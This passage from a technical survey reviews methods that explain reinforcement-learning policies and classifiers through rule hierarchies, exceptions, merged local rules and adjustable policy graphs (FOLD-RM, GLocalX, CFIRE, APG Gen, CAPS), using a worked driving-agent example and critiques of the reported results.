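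The version for more than two categories, and therefore for agents with more than two actions, comes from Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-RM*. The algorithm takes the most common category among the examples and treats the examples in it as positive and all others as negative. It then adds conditions to a rule one at a time, choosing each by information gain, which rewards clean separation much as Gini impurity does. After each condition it discards the examples that the rule no longer covers and checks whether

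$$n_{\text{wrong}} \le \text{ratio} \times n_{\text{right}},$$

where the two counts are the negative and positive examples that the rule still covers. Once this holds, the algorithm swaps the two groups, so that the rule's mistakes become the positive examples, and runs the same procedure on them. Whatever rule it finds there is the exception. That rule can make mistakes too, so the algorithm swaps again and looks for exceptions to it.

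In the driving log, the most common action is "keep speed", with 765 positive and 235 negative states. If "long gap" scores best, as it did for CART, the rule covers 680 positive and 20 negative states. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5 in all their experiments, which sets the limit here at 340 negative states, so 20 is well under it. The algorithm then swaps the positive and negative groups, searches for a condition that separates the 20 states from the 680, and finds "pedestrian". The first finished rule is "keep speed with a long gap, unless there is a pedestrian". The algorithm removes the 680 states that this rule gets right, "brake" becomes the most common action among the other 320, and the procedure starts again.

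The ratio determines whether the algorithm narrows a rule or gives it an exception. Suppose the algorithm has reached the rule "brake if the gap is short", which is right in 215 states and wrong in 85. A ratio of 0.5 allows up to 107 wrong states, so the algorithm keeps the rule and looks for exceptions, such as "pulling away". If the ratio is 0.3, the limit drops to 64, so the algorithm keeps adding conditions and may arrive at a refinement such as "brake if the gap is short and closing". *FOLD-TR* (2022), which adapts the method to ranking, describes the ratio as the user's control over how deeply exceptions nest.

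Unlike exceptions in ripple-down rules, exceptions in FOLD-RM only block a rule and do not supply another answer. In an example by Wang and colleagues, mammals live on land unless they are whales, and a separate rule further down puts whales in the water. This hardly matters with two actions, but with ten a reader has to search the list for what the agent does instead. FOLD-RM also differs in producing an ordered list of rules, each with its own exceptions, in which a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. This gives readers the same problem as the ordered Mario rules of Coppens and colleagues, although the exceptions keep the list shorter.

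No set of conditions explains the ten states in which the invented agent keeps its speed although the gap is short and closing, because nothing in the log sets them apart. When the original FOLD algorithm finds no rule for such states, it lists them one by one, which helps reveal noise. Such a list would also be useful in an explanation of an agent, because it would show a person exactly where the features don't account for the agent's behavior.

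#### Rule counts and accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested FOLD-RM on standard classification datasets, training on nine tenths of each and testing on the rest, and repeating this ten times. The dataset closest to a policy comes from a wall-following robot. It has 5,456 rows, 24 features and four possible moves, and FOLD-RM predicted the move with 99% accuracy using about 30 rules. Other tasks needed far more rules, with 219 for 96% accuracy on handwritten digits and 186 for 91% on a dataset of dry beans. On two datasets, FOLD-RM was far less accurate than the boosted-tree program XGBoost, scoring 33% against 100% on *avila* and 8% against 45% on *yeast*.

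Some of the comparisons that make these results look strong next to the paper's other methods are suspect. On a dataset of brain recordings with two categories, XGBoost scored 50% and a neural network 49%, while always guessing the larger category would score 55%, so something was probably wrong with the way those baselines were run. FOLD-RM itself sometimes did no better than a single rule without exceptions. In the data on heroin use, 1,605 of 1,885 people belong to one category, so such a rule is right 85% of the time. FOLD-RM learned 12 rules and scored 84%. When the method is applied to an agent that mostly repeats one action, it is worth checking whether the learned rules do better than always predicting that action.

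The successor, FOLD-SE, is designed to produce shorter lists. Wang and Gupta report that an older rule learner, RIPPER, used 180 rules to predict rain in Australia with 63% accuracy, and that FOLD-R++, the two-category forerunner of FOLD-RM, used 48 rules for 79%. They consider even 48 too many. FOLD-SE chooses conditions with a measure derived from Gini impurity and prunes the rules learned late, which cover few examples. Changing only the measure sharply reduced the number of rules at the same accuracy. The change had no such effect on ordinary decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not know why.

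The FOLD-SE paper also reports that earlier rule learners can produce quite different rules after a small change in the training data, and FOLD-SE is designed to give nearly the same rules each time. This stability matters for explanations because two logs of the same agent should not lead to different accounts of it. Pruning rules that cover few examples is riskier, since it could again remove the rule about pedestrians.

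Work on the FOLD family continues, but mostly on ordinary datasets. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025), for example, compares the two algorithms as classifiers and does not cover agents. The closest method to policy extraction is SHAP-FOLD, from *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (2019), which extracts defaults and exceptions from an already trained model. A policy with a fixed set of actions also classifies states, so the same approach should in principle work for it.

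### When a child rule is worth keeping

Any rule becomes more precise if we add enough conditions, so we need a test for whether a more specific rule has earned its place. Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, offer a simple one. They call a rule a *probabilistic law* if it is more probable than every rule that one gets by removing some of its conditions. For a rule with a set of conditions $C$ and an action $a$, this amounts to

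$$p(C' \to a) < p(C \to a) \quad \text{for every } C' \subsetneq C,$$

where $p$ is the precision of the rule in the log.

Their own rules predict the effects of actions, for example that turning right when an object is on the right will bring it to the front. An agent on a grid learns these rules from experience and combines them into plans for collecting objects in the correct order. The rules are therefore part of a learning agent rather than explanations of one that is already trained. Applying the test to a surrogate's rules, with the agent's action as the conclusion, adapts it to a different purpose.

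"Short gap: brake" has a precision of 71.7%, compared with 23.5% for its only more general version, "always: brake", so the rule passes. "Short gap and closing: brake" has a precision of 95.5%, which beats both, but it also has to beat "closing: brake". If the gap is also closing in 100 long-gap states where the agent keeps its speed, "closing: brake" is right in 210 of 320 states, or 65.6%, and the longer rule passes. If the gap never closes in the long-gap states, "closing: brake" is right in 210 of 220 states, the same as the longer rule. The longer rule then fails, as it should, because "short gap" adds nothing.

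The test suits refinements, but it can give the wrong answer for exceptions. The rule "if the gap is short and the lead car is pulling away, keep speed" is right in 75 of 80 states (93.8%). Suppose the lead car also pulls away in 300 long-gap states, and the agent always keeps its speed there. The shorter rule "if the lead car is pulling away, keep speed" is then right in 375 of 380 states (98.7%), so the longer rule is not a law under the definition. But without the longer rule, "if the gap is short, brake" would apply to those 80 states and be right in five, lowering fidelity by seven percentage points. The test for an exception should compare it with the rule it overrides, by subtracting the number of states it newly gets wrong from the number it corrects (here 75 − 5 = 70).

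The two kinds of child rule, refinements and exceptions, often come from the same split. The test on closing divides the 300 short-gap states into 220 where the agent brakes 95.5% of the time and 80 where it brakes 6.3%. Adding the first group as a refinement under "short gap: brake" changes no answers, while adding the second as an exception corrects 70. If the agent had braked in 60 of those 80 states instead of five, the refinement would still be more precise than its parent, but an exception would not help, because braking would be the best single answer in both groups.

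A rule can also pass the test by chance. If a blue car happens to be in the next lane in 150 of the short-gap states and the agent brakes in 109 of them, "short gap and blue car: brake" is right 72.7% of the time, slightly more often than "short gap: brake", and may well pass. Demin and Ponomaryov therefore set minimum levels for a rule's probability and statistical confidence, and stop refining a rule when the last added condition improved it too little.

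Their search can also miss rules. It examines all short rules up to a chosen length, then extends the ones that pass, one condition at a time. If it starts with single conditions, it would miss the rules for the agent from the previous section that turns left when exactly one of two lights is on. No rule about one light passes the test, so the search has nothing to extend and would need to examine pairs from the start.

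### Exceptions in reinforcement learning agents

The clearest use of learned exceptions in reinforcement learning is in text-based games, where the agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks from a list of possible actions. Basu, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLORER*, combine a neural network, which explores, with a set of rules, which the agent follows when they apply. After each episode the agent updates its rules from the actions that earned a reward. It might learn that apples go in the fridge, try this with a rotten apple and get no reward. It then adds an exception:

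- An item goes in the fridge if it is an apple and not abnormal.
- An item is abnormal if it is rotten.

The learner requires every exception to cover fewer examples than its default. A second component generalizes the rules using WordNet, a database of word meanings, so a rule about apples can become one about fruit. It sometimes generalizes too far. One printed rule puts any "structure" in the fridge, though with a low confidence score.

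Basu and colleagues compared their agent, EXPLORER, with a text-only neural network on games about cooking and tidying a house. In the cooking games, EXPLORER without its WordNet component scored higher at all four levels, for example 0.58 against 0.35 (out of 1) on the second. In the tidying games, with objects that neither agent had seen in training, EXPLORER's best version scored 0.83 against 0.30 on the hard games but 0.64 against 0.73 on the medium ones, partly because generalizing over locations (a clothes line and a clothes drier, for instance) produced many wrong rules. Basu and colleagues tested EXPLORER with and without generalization but never without exceptions, so the experiments do not show how much the exceptions contribute.

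EXPLORER's rules describe only part of the agent's behavior, because the neural network chooses the action when no rule applies or when a rule gives an action that the game does not allow. The rules are also part of the agent, so they do not show that the same kind of rules could describe a separately trained network.

Very few methods keep general and specific rules together to explain a finished policy. The layered Mario rules of Coppens and colleagues are still the best example, and comparable methods from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) comes fairly close. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from a trained deep network, including negative rules for situations where the policy avoids a certain action. Like the exceptions in FOLD-RM, a negative rule excludes one action without naming another. LEGIBLE then generalizes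 the rules and enforces them while the agent runs to see whether the policy does better or worse. It is a way to test and improve a policy, and it does not arrange the specific rules under the general ones for a person to read.

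## Building general rules by merging specific ones

Decision trees and exceptions both start with general rules and add detail. Another approach starts with rules that each explain a single decision and repeatedly merges the two most similar ones. Each merge creates a parent rule above two children, so the merges form a hierarchy, with hundreds of narrow rules at the bottom and a few broad ones near the top.

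### From single decisions to a dendrogram

Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed this approach for classifiers. They assume that a classifier can be very complicated overall but behave simply around any one case, and that similar cases usually have similar explanations.

The method needs a *local rule* for every case. An earlier method called LORE can produce these. It generates artificial cases similar to the real one, has the classifier label them, and fits a small decision tree to the labels. The path the real case follows through this tree is its local rule. Another method, Anchors, searches for a condition that almost guarantees the classifier's answer, even when the other features change.

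Merging requires two functions. A distance function compares two rules and returns 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A merge function returns the narrowest rule that covers everything the two rules cover. The algorithm finds the closest pair, replaces it with the merged rule, and records the distance. It repeats these steps until one rule remains. The recorded merges form a *dendrogram*, a tree diagram that shows each merge at a height equal to the distance between the merged rules.

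In their test, Pedreschi and colleagues measured distance by the cases that two rules share. If the rules cover the sets $C_1$ and $C_2$, the Jaccard distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

Suppose the driving agent has three local rules for braking. One applies when the gap is 5–15 metres and closing (120 states), another when it is 10–20 metres and closing (150 states), and the third when there is a pedestrian (20 states). The first two share 100 states, so their distance is 1 − 100/170, or 0.41, and they merge into "gap of 5–20 metres and closing: brake". The pedestrian rule shares no states with this merged rule, so the last merge has a height of 1. The narrowest rule that covers both has no conditions, so it is "always: brake", which is wrong in 765 of the 1,000 states. The top of a dendrogram may therefore be useless, whereas the top of a decision tree at least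 gives the most common action.

The choice of where to cut therefore matters a lot. Pedreschi and colleagues score the set of rules at every possible cut. The score rewards fidelity and penalises the number and size of the rules, and the cut with the best score becomes the explanation. One such score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

where $k$ measures complexity (the number of rules, in their test), $n$ is the number of cases, and $L$ is the probability that the rules assign to the classifier's actual answers. Lower is better. For a layered explanation, one would keep several cuts instead of only the best one.

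They tried this on a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, using COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. Merging reduced about 600 rules to about 50 with "comparable" fidelity, but they give no exact figure and call the test preliminary.

Merging can also reveal a pattern that none of the local rules contains. In one of their examples, one rule refuses credit if the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance is at most 300, and another does so with the two limits swapped. They suggest merging these into a rule with limits of $a$ and $500 - a$, where $a$ can be anything from 200 to 300, instead of drawing a box around both. The merged rule covers everyone whose balances are each at most 300 and add up to at most 500. Part of that boundary is diagonal, so an ordinary decision tree would need a staircase of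 rules to approximate it.

The quality of the merged rules depends on the local rules. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) argues that local rules are usually generated independently, so two nearly identical cases may get inconsistent explanations. For example, LORE's artificial cases are partly random, so it might give one braking state a rule about the gap and a nearly identical state a rule about speed. Merging those two rules would then build chance differences in sampling into the general rule.

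### GLocalX: joining and cutting rules

The 2018 proposal does not specify how to merge two rules that give different answers. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) provides an algorithm for this, which merges sets of rules that each start as a single local rule. The algorithm ranks all pairs of sets by how much their coverage overlaps and tries to merge the most similar pair on a random batch of 128 cases.

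When rules from the two sets cover the same case and give the same answer, GLocalX *joins* them, feature by feature:

- If both rules restrict a feature and the ranges overlap, the new range is their union.
- If both restrict it and the ranges are apart, the new range spans both and the space between them.
- If only one of them restricts it, the new rule ignores the feature.

For example, merging "deny credit to office clerks aged 50 or over" with "deny credit to anyone aged 40 or over" gives "deny credit to anyone aged 40 or over".

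When two rules give different answers, GLocalX *cuts* the one with lower fidelity by removing the ranges it shares with the other, which stays unchanged. Suppose the better rule is "gap under 20 metres and speed over 30 km/h: brake" and the weaker one is "gap under 40 metres and speed over 10 km/h: keep speed". After the cut, the weaker rule covers only gaps of 20–40 metres at speeds of 10–30 km/h. The cut also removes cases where the rules didn't conflict. For example, at 50 km/h with a gap of 30 metres, only the weaker rule applied before the cut, and now neither does.

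GLocalX keeps a merge if it does not make the BIC worse, and otherwise tries the next pair. When no pair passes, it stops, so the hierarchy can end in several separate branches. Setzu and colleagues use fidelity in place of the log-likelihood $\ln L$ and the average number of conditions per rule as the complexity $k$. If these values are used unscaled in the standard formula, rule length affects the score far more than fidelity does. With 128 cases, shortening the average rule by one condition improves the score by 4.9, while reducing fidelity from 100% to 0% worsens it by 2.

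Finally, a filter keeps only the rules with the highest fidelity. If several remaining rules apply to a case, the most accurate one determines the prediction. If none applies, the prediction is the most common class.

Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on four two-class datasets, on income, reoffending, credit and tax fraud. The classifiers were random forests on all four datasets, and neural networks and support vector machines on the first two. The table shows fidelity on new cases and the number of rules for two of the classifiers.

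| Explanation | Reoffending (COMPAS), random forest | Income, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All local rules, unmerged | 65.8%, 1,515 rules | 88.0%, 6,838 rules |
| GLocalX | 87.0%, 6 rules | 91.2%, 5 rules |
| Decision tree, depth limit 4 | 88.6%, 30 rules | 90.8%, 28 rules |
| Decision tree, no limit | 90.6%, 452 rules | 91.7%, 1,068 rules |

Fidelities this high with five or six rules are impressive, though the rules are longer than those of the shallow trees (six conditions on average for the income network, against 2.7). It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from merging, because the comparison omits local rules that were filtered but not merged, and the filter alone has a large effect. With a loose filter, GLocalX explained the COMPAS forest with 27 rules and a fidelity of 82.9%. A stricter filter left nine rules and raised fidelity to 87.3%. Extra rules can lower fidelity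 here because they can outvote better ones, whereas extra detail in a decision tree never lowers fidelity on the log. The comparison also lacks a baseline that always gives the most common answer, which would help in judging the 78.6% that two rules reached on the credit data.

The six COMPAS rules from one run are short enough to check by eye, and their labels were probably swapped somewhere. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, and another predicts that people with fewer than two will. Yet the people whom the rules class as reoffenders have 9.9 prior offences on average, against 2.8 for the others. Three of the six rules are refinements of others on the list. These refinements affect the outcome only where rules with opposite predictions overlap, because a refinement may be accurate enough to override an opposing rule that its parent could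 not.

The record of merges in GLocalX is not quite a rule tree in the sense used so far, because a higher level can leave out cases that a lower level explained. A joined rule covers everything its children cover, but cutting a rule shrinks its coverage. Setzu and colleagues evaluate only the final list, not the levels in between.

### A merge that fails

Two correct rules can still have a bad common generalisation. For example, the grid agent from Coppens and colleagues walks to the top right corner and avoids the mud in the middle. Their detailed rules imply one rule that the agent can always go right in columns 0–7, and another that it can always go right in columns 10–18. Both are correct in every cell they cover, 160 and 180 cells respectively.

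There is a gap between the two ranges, so the narrowest rule that covers both, "columns 0–18: go right", also covers the gap. This adds 40 cells, in columns 8 and 9. Going right is fine in 36 of them. In the other four, the agent goes up or down to avoid the mud or get out of it.

The merged rule is right in 376 of 380 cells, or 98.9%. Any scoring method that allows a loss of one percentage point of fidelity to remove a rule would favor this merge. But someone who follows the rule along the middle row walks into the mud, where they lose 10 points for entering a cell instead of the usual one.

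The merge does no harm if the narrow rules for the four cells survive and take precedence. "Go right" then becomes a general rule with exceptions, which is how Coppens and colleagues present it. GLocalX can produce the same structure because it uses the most accurate applicable rule. Discarding the narrow rules afterwards because they cover so few states is dangerous. It would be safer to check separately the states that the merged rule covers but the original rules did not. Here the precision on those new cells is only 90%, and looking at the four errors would show what they have in common.

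### CFIRE: from feature attributions to rules

Many explanation methods produce *attributions* instead of rules. An attribution gives every feature a number for how strongly it influenced one decision, such as 0.6 for the gap and 0.3 for the closing speed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, turn such numbers into rules, one class at a time:

1. For each case in the class, CFIRE lists the features that account for more than 1% of the total attribution.
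2. It looks for combinations of features that appear together in at least 1% of these lists. It keeps only *closed* combinations, which means that adding any further feature would lose some of the lists. If every list with "closing" also contains "gap", then "closing" alone is not closed, but "gap and closing" may be.
3. For each combination, it draws the smallest box around the cases whose lists contain it. If too many cases from other classes fall inside, a decision tree divides the box into smaller ones.
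4. It repeatedly picks the box that covers the most cases not yet covered, until the chosen boxes cover the class.

The boxes stay close to the observed cases, so they don't span unexplored space the way a join can. But this also leaves some new cases outside every box.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 tabular datasets because equally accurate networks may reach their answers in different ways, and some are harder to explain than others. For 687 of the 700 networks, CFIRE produced rules for every class with better-than-chance precision. The average F1 score, which combines precision and coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 with about four rules on blood donor data and 0.91 with about 35 rules on data about types of dry bean, but only 0.55 with 19 rules on vehicle data.

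Anchors scored lower than CFIRE on 13 of the 14 datasets when limited to the same number of rules. Without the limit, it beat CFIRE on eight of the 14 but needed 2.2 times as many rules on average. It was also much slower, taking over two hours per network on a dataset of spam emails, while CFIRE took about three minutes.

The choice of attribution method also affects the rules. For one of the blood-donor networks, LIME attributions led to a rule that identifies donors partly by how recently they last gave blood. With Integrated Gradients, recency appeared only in the rule for people who did not donate. The two sets of rules agreed with the network almost equally well (F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895), so the scores could not show which features the network relied on.

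CFIRE outputs a flat list of rules for each class. Müller and colleagues call it top-down because it looks for patterns across all cases at once instead of combining finished local rules. A hierarchy might still be possible, since one closed combination often contains another. For example, boxes on the gap alone could sit above boxes on the gap and closing speed, though nobody seems to have tested this.

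### What changes when the classifier is a policy

All three methods were designed for classifiers and tested on tables in which each row is a separate person or object. They would also run on a policy's log without much change, although GLocalX is written for two classes and would have to be extended to handle more, which Setzu and colleagues expect to be easy. The results would need more careful interpretation, because the states in a log come in sequences.

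Consecutive states are often nearly identical, so a car that waits at a red light for 200 time steps adds almost the same local rule 200 times. The overlap between two rules therefore depends heavily on how long the agent stayed in each situation. Randomly splitting states into training and test sets also puts near-copies in both sets, which makes fidelity look better than it is. Splitting the log by whole episodes avoids this.

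Local rules depend on artificial cases, but many combinations of features never occur in an episode. A method that changes one feature at a time might produce a state where a car is pulling away while the gap to it shrinks. The policy still outputs an action for this state, but training never shaped that action, so a rule based on it may describe nothing the agent does in practice. Setzu and colleagues report that GLocalX lost at most about three percentage points of fidelity when it used artificial cases instead of real ones. This result may not hold when states must be physically reachable.

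A wrong action also changes which states come next, as with the agent that walks into the mud, whereas a wrong answer for one row of a table has no effect on the next row. A merge that looks harmless in the log may therefore lead to situations the log does not contain.

Work on agents includes related steps. ORCAID merges regions of the state space, and LEGIBLE generalises extracted rules and uses them to test the policy. Policies also differ from classifiers in that they may have several equally good actions in the same state, which directly affects how many rules can merge.

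### Rules that match any near-optimal action

In most cells of the muddy grid, going up and going right are equally good. If the log records only one of them, chosen at random, neighbouring cells get arbitrarily different labels and their rules cannot merge. Coppens and colleagues showed this with CN2, a standard algorithm that learns an ordered list of rules. When given one random optimal action per cell, CN2 divided the grid into several patches of "up" and "right".

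Their remedy is to label each state with a set of acceptable actions. CN2 searches for general rules directly and does not merge local ones, but the same labels would help a merging algorithm. If the policy $\pi$ gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(s,a)$ in state $s$, the set is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \{a : \pi(s,a) \ge \tau \max_{a'} \pi(s,a')\}.$$

They used $\tau = 0.9$, so an action is acceptable if its probability is at least 90% of the highest one. With probabilities of 0.46 for "right", 0.43 for "jump" and 0.11 for "left", the threshold is 0.414, so both "right" and "jump" are acceptable.

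Ordinary CN2 scores a rule by its coverage multiplied by how much its precision exceeds the average. In the set-valued version, the score becomes

$$\text{WRA}_{\text{set}} = \frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right),$$

where $E$ is the number of states, $P$ is the number in which the rule's action is acceptable, and $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{P}$ are the same counts among the states that the rule covers. This score produced the two-rule overview of the grid described earlier (right, then up).

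These two rules would score very badly on strict fidelity. Ignoring the mud, the grid has 399 cells besides the goal. Both actions are optimal in 361 of them, and only one is optimal in the other 38, which lie along the top row and the last column. If the agent breaks ties at random, the rules match its action in about half of the 361 cells and all of the 38, for a fidelity of 54.8%. Yet they never recommend a worse action than the agent's. A tolerant version of fidelity counts a state as correct if the rule's action is in $\mathcal{L}(s)$. By this measure, the rules score 100%.

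A rule can score full marks on the tolerant figure even if it describes a path that the agent never takes. Suppose an agent always goes up first and then right, although its probabilities for the two moves are almost equal. The rule "Go right, then up" would still get full marks. The strict figure is more informative for predicting the agent's movements, while the tolerant one is better for judging whether the rules capture what the agent treats as good enough, so it makes sense to report both.

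Depending on how the agent learned, near-equal probabilities may not mean that the actions are about equally good. Coppens and colleagues chose the training algorithm BDPI because its probabilities estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Other algorithms do not guarantee this. Coppens and colleagues also suggest applying the formula directly to estimates of future reward, but this fails when the rewards are negative, as they are in the grid. If the best action is worth −10, the threshold is −9, and no action reaches it.

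#### The Mario rules

In the Mario experiment, Coppens and colleagues trained a BDPI agent on one level, where red coins earn points and green and blue ones lose them. The agent chooses among six actions based on a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario. They recorded 50 episodes, converted the action probabilities into sets, and searched for rules with at most five conditions that each cover at least 20 states. To keep the rules readable, they used only the squares above and in front of Mario. The search produced the list of ten rules, one of which moves Mario right when one particular square contains a brick and another contains a red coin.

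Tolerance for near-ties may have contributed to the excessive jumping that made these rules perform badly. Jumping is acceptable in many states, so a rule that always jumps matches most of the sets of acceptable actions. But an action can be acceptable at every step and still make no progress when repeated. Alternating between acceptable actions can also fail. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle equally well on either side, but it can hit the obstacle if it keeps switching between steering left and steering right.

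Coppens and colleagues found the child rules through a second search. They let the original agent play an episode and noted every state in which the rules gave a different action from the agent's. They assigned each of these states to the rule responsible, added states in which that rule had matched the agent, and searched again, starting from that rule. The fourth rule, for example, is to jump when two particular squares are empty. One of its child rules adds five conditions, including that a certain square contains no red or blue coin, and changes the action to moving right.

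Coppens and colleagues report neither the number of child rules nor their fidelity, strict or tolerant. The experiment therefore shows that the full list plays about as well as the agent on this level, but not how closely the list matches the agent's choices. They report the comparison with ordinary CN2 only for the grid, so it is unclear how much the sets of acceptable actions reduced the number of rules in Mario.

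## Policy graphs at adjustable levels of detail

Rules give the agent's action in each situation but not the order in which situations follow one another. This is why the ten Mario rules failed to get Mario through the level even though they matched many single decisions. A *policy graph* adds the order. Each node is a group of states, and the arrows show which action the agent takes and how likely it is to reach each of the other groups. If the groups come from a tree, cutting the tree higher or lower gives a smaller or larger graph of the same agent.

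### Abstract policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced graphs of this kind, calling them *abstract policy graphs*. Ideally, the agent takes roughly the same actions from every state in a node, both now and at every later step. Checking this directly would mean following the agent onward from every state. The paper's algorithm, APG Gen, instead compares the states' values (the future reward the agent expects), assuming that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures.

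APG Gen handles policies that always take the same action in the same state, and it needs yes-or-no features. It first sorts the logged states by action. It then repeatedly splits a group on the feature that matters most for the value within that group. The importance of a feature $f$ in a group $c$ is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states in which the feature is off and on, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of those states. The invented driving agent brakes in 235 states, 20 of them with a pedestrian. If the average value is 60 without a pedestrian and 40 with one, the importance of "pedestrian" is $20 \times \sqrt{0.915 \times 0.085} \approx 5.6$. It would be 10 if half the braking states had a pedestrian, so rare features lose some weight but far from all of it. Splitting stops when no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.

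APG Gen then counts where the agent goes from each group at every time step, whereas TripleTree counts whole visits. In the TripleTree example, 30 of the driving agent's 40 visits to "long gap, no pedestrian" ended with the gap closing, a probability of 0.75. If those visits lasted 680 steps in total, the policy graph's arrow to "gap closing" would have a probability of 30/680, or 4.4%, and the arrow from the node back to itself would have a probability of 640/680, or 94.1%.

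Predicting several steps ahead requires assuming that the next node depends only on the current one, however long the agent has been there (the *Markov assumption*). The average visit in the example lasts 17 steps. Even if every real visit lasted exactly 17 steps, the graph would give a 5.9% chance of leaving at each step, and about one predicted visit in eight would last more than 34 steps.

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on an invented manufacturing task in which the agent makes items that serve as parts for other items. They computed the policies with a standard planning algorithm and trained no neural networks. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Graphs built from a log covering 10% of the non-terminal states correctly showed whether a feature was important in over 93% of cases, and this rose to 98.7% when the log covered 80%. Predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently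 right when the task had no randomness, but with randomness they became steadily less accurate for actions further in the future.

The graphs also stayed small as the tasks grew from 32 states to more than a billion, and the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. But Topin and Veloso generated only tasks that take about two actions per item, and they suggest that the length of the solution determines the size of the graph. An agent with longer or more varied episodes might need a much larger graph.

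A rule's condition should be enough to predict the action, but a node's features may not be, because states are sorted by action first. A node's description consists of an action and some feature values, so one graph can contain both "keep speed, long gap" and "brake, no pedestrian". A state with a long gap and no pedestrian fits the features of both nodes, and only the agent's action shows which one it belongs to. The graph can still put an action in context once we know it.

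### CAPS: one tree, several graphs

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) made the policy graph's level of detail adjustable. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extended the method with information about what would happen if the agent acted differently. CAPS accepts continuous features and policies that choose at random among several actions. It needs fewer than 500 logged time steps, each recording the state, the action, the next state, the value, and the *entropy* of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy is high when the agent is undecided and 0 when it is certain.

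CAPS groups the states with CLTree, a 2004 algorithm that turns clustering into a decision-tree problem. CLTree scatters fake data points evenly over the whole space and grows a tree to separate the real points from the fake ones. Suppose a log contains 100 distances to the car ahead, 60 of them at 5–15 metres and 40 at 60–80 metres, and we add 100 fake distances spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres. The range from 5 to 15 metres then holds 60 real and 10 fake points, the range from 60 to 80 holds 40 real and 20 fake, and the range between them holds 45 fake points and no real ones. The tree splits near 5, 15, 60 and 80 metres, where the proportion of real points changes, and the two ranges where real points outnumber fake ones are the clusters.

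These boundaries depend on where the data is dense, which need not be where the agent changes its action. If the driving agent brakes below 20 metres and the logged gaps are spread evenly around 20, the density gives CLTree no basis for splitting there. CAPS therefore clusters on the action and the value as well as the state. This makes the groups more uniform, but it brings back APG Gen's problem, because a group's boundary may now depend on the action the group is supposed to explain. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object to this as circular reasoning.

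Cutting the CLTree at a given height gives one set of clusters, and so one graph. The clusters at different heights are nested, but the arrows have to be recalculated at each height, and merging clusters can hide differences between them. Suppose the driving agent moves to a long gap in 2 of the 220 states where a short gap is closing (0.9%) and in 20 of the 80 where the lead car is pulling away (25%). The merged node "short gap" has a single arrow to "long gap" with probability 22/300, or 7.3%, which is a poor prediction for both kinds of state.

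### Choosing the height

Readers can pick a height themselves, but CAPS also recommends one. It chooses the height $l$ whose set of clusters $C_l$ minimises

$$\zeta(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha\,|C_l|.$$

The first term is the error in predicting values. In the second term, $H$ is the entropy of $\Pi(c)$, the share of states in cluster $c$ in which the agent takes each action. The third term adds a penalty of $\alpha$ for every node. The formula resembles cost-complexity pruning, but uses value error and entropy instead of wrong actions.

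The entropy term is an average over clusters, so a cluster of five states counts as much as one of 455. For example, a log of 500 states might have nine clusters of five states, each with a single action, and one cluster of 455 states split evenly between two actions. With logarithms to base 2, the large cluster has an entropy of 1 and the others have 0, so the average over clusters is 0.1. Weighted by the number of states, it would be 0.91, which better reflects that the graph is almost useless for most of the log. The penalty per node discourages such small clusters but does not remove the distortion.

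The value error compares the average value of each cluster's states, $V_{gt}(c)$, with an estimate based on the arrows:

$$\zeta(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(V_{gt}(c) - V_{est}(c)\right)^2, \qquad V_{est}(c) = \gamma \sum_{c'} P^*(c,c')\,V_{gt}(c'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P^*$ the estimated transition probability. A state's value is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it, but the printed estimate leaves out the reward.

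Leaving out the reward can reverse the ranking of two graphs. In an episode of ten steps, with a reward of −1 at each step and no discounting, the values run from −10 to −1. A graph with one node per step reproduces the episode perfectly, but each node's value is estimated from the next node's, so the node worth −10 is estimated at −9. Every other estimate is also off by 1, which gives a value error of 1. If all ten steps share one node, its average value is −5.5 and nine of the ten steps stay inside it. The estimate is then −4.95, and the squared error is 0.30. Adding the reward changes the errors to 0 for the detailed graph and 0.20 for the single node, which correctly ranks the detailed graph first.

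Both versions of the paper print the formula this way. In the paper's experiments, the value error fell as the graphs grew, so the omission may be a misprint that never affected the code.

Another problem is that the recommended height depends on the units of reward, because multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies the value error by 100 and leaves the entropy unchanged. The height also depends on $\alpha$, for which neither version gives a value.

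### Labelling the nodes in words

CAPS gives each node a description that people can read. Users supply short yes-or-no statements about the state, called *predicates*, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left slowly", and sort them into groups of mutually exclusive ones. For each cluster, CAPS keeps the predicates that hold in more than a set share $\beta$ of the cluster's states. It joins two predicates from the same group with "or". It joins predicates from different groups with "and" if they are strongly correlated across the cluster's states, and with "or" otherwise.

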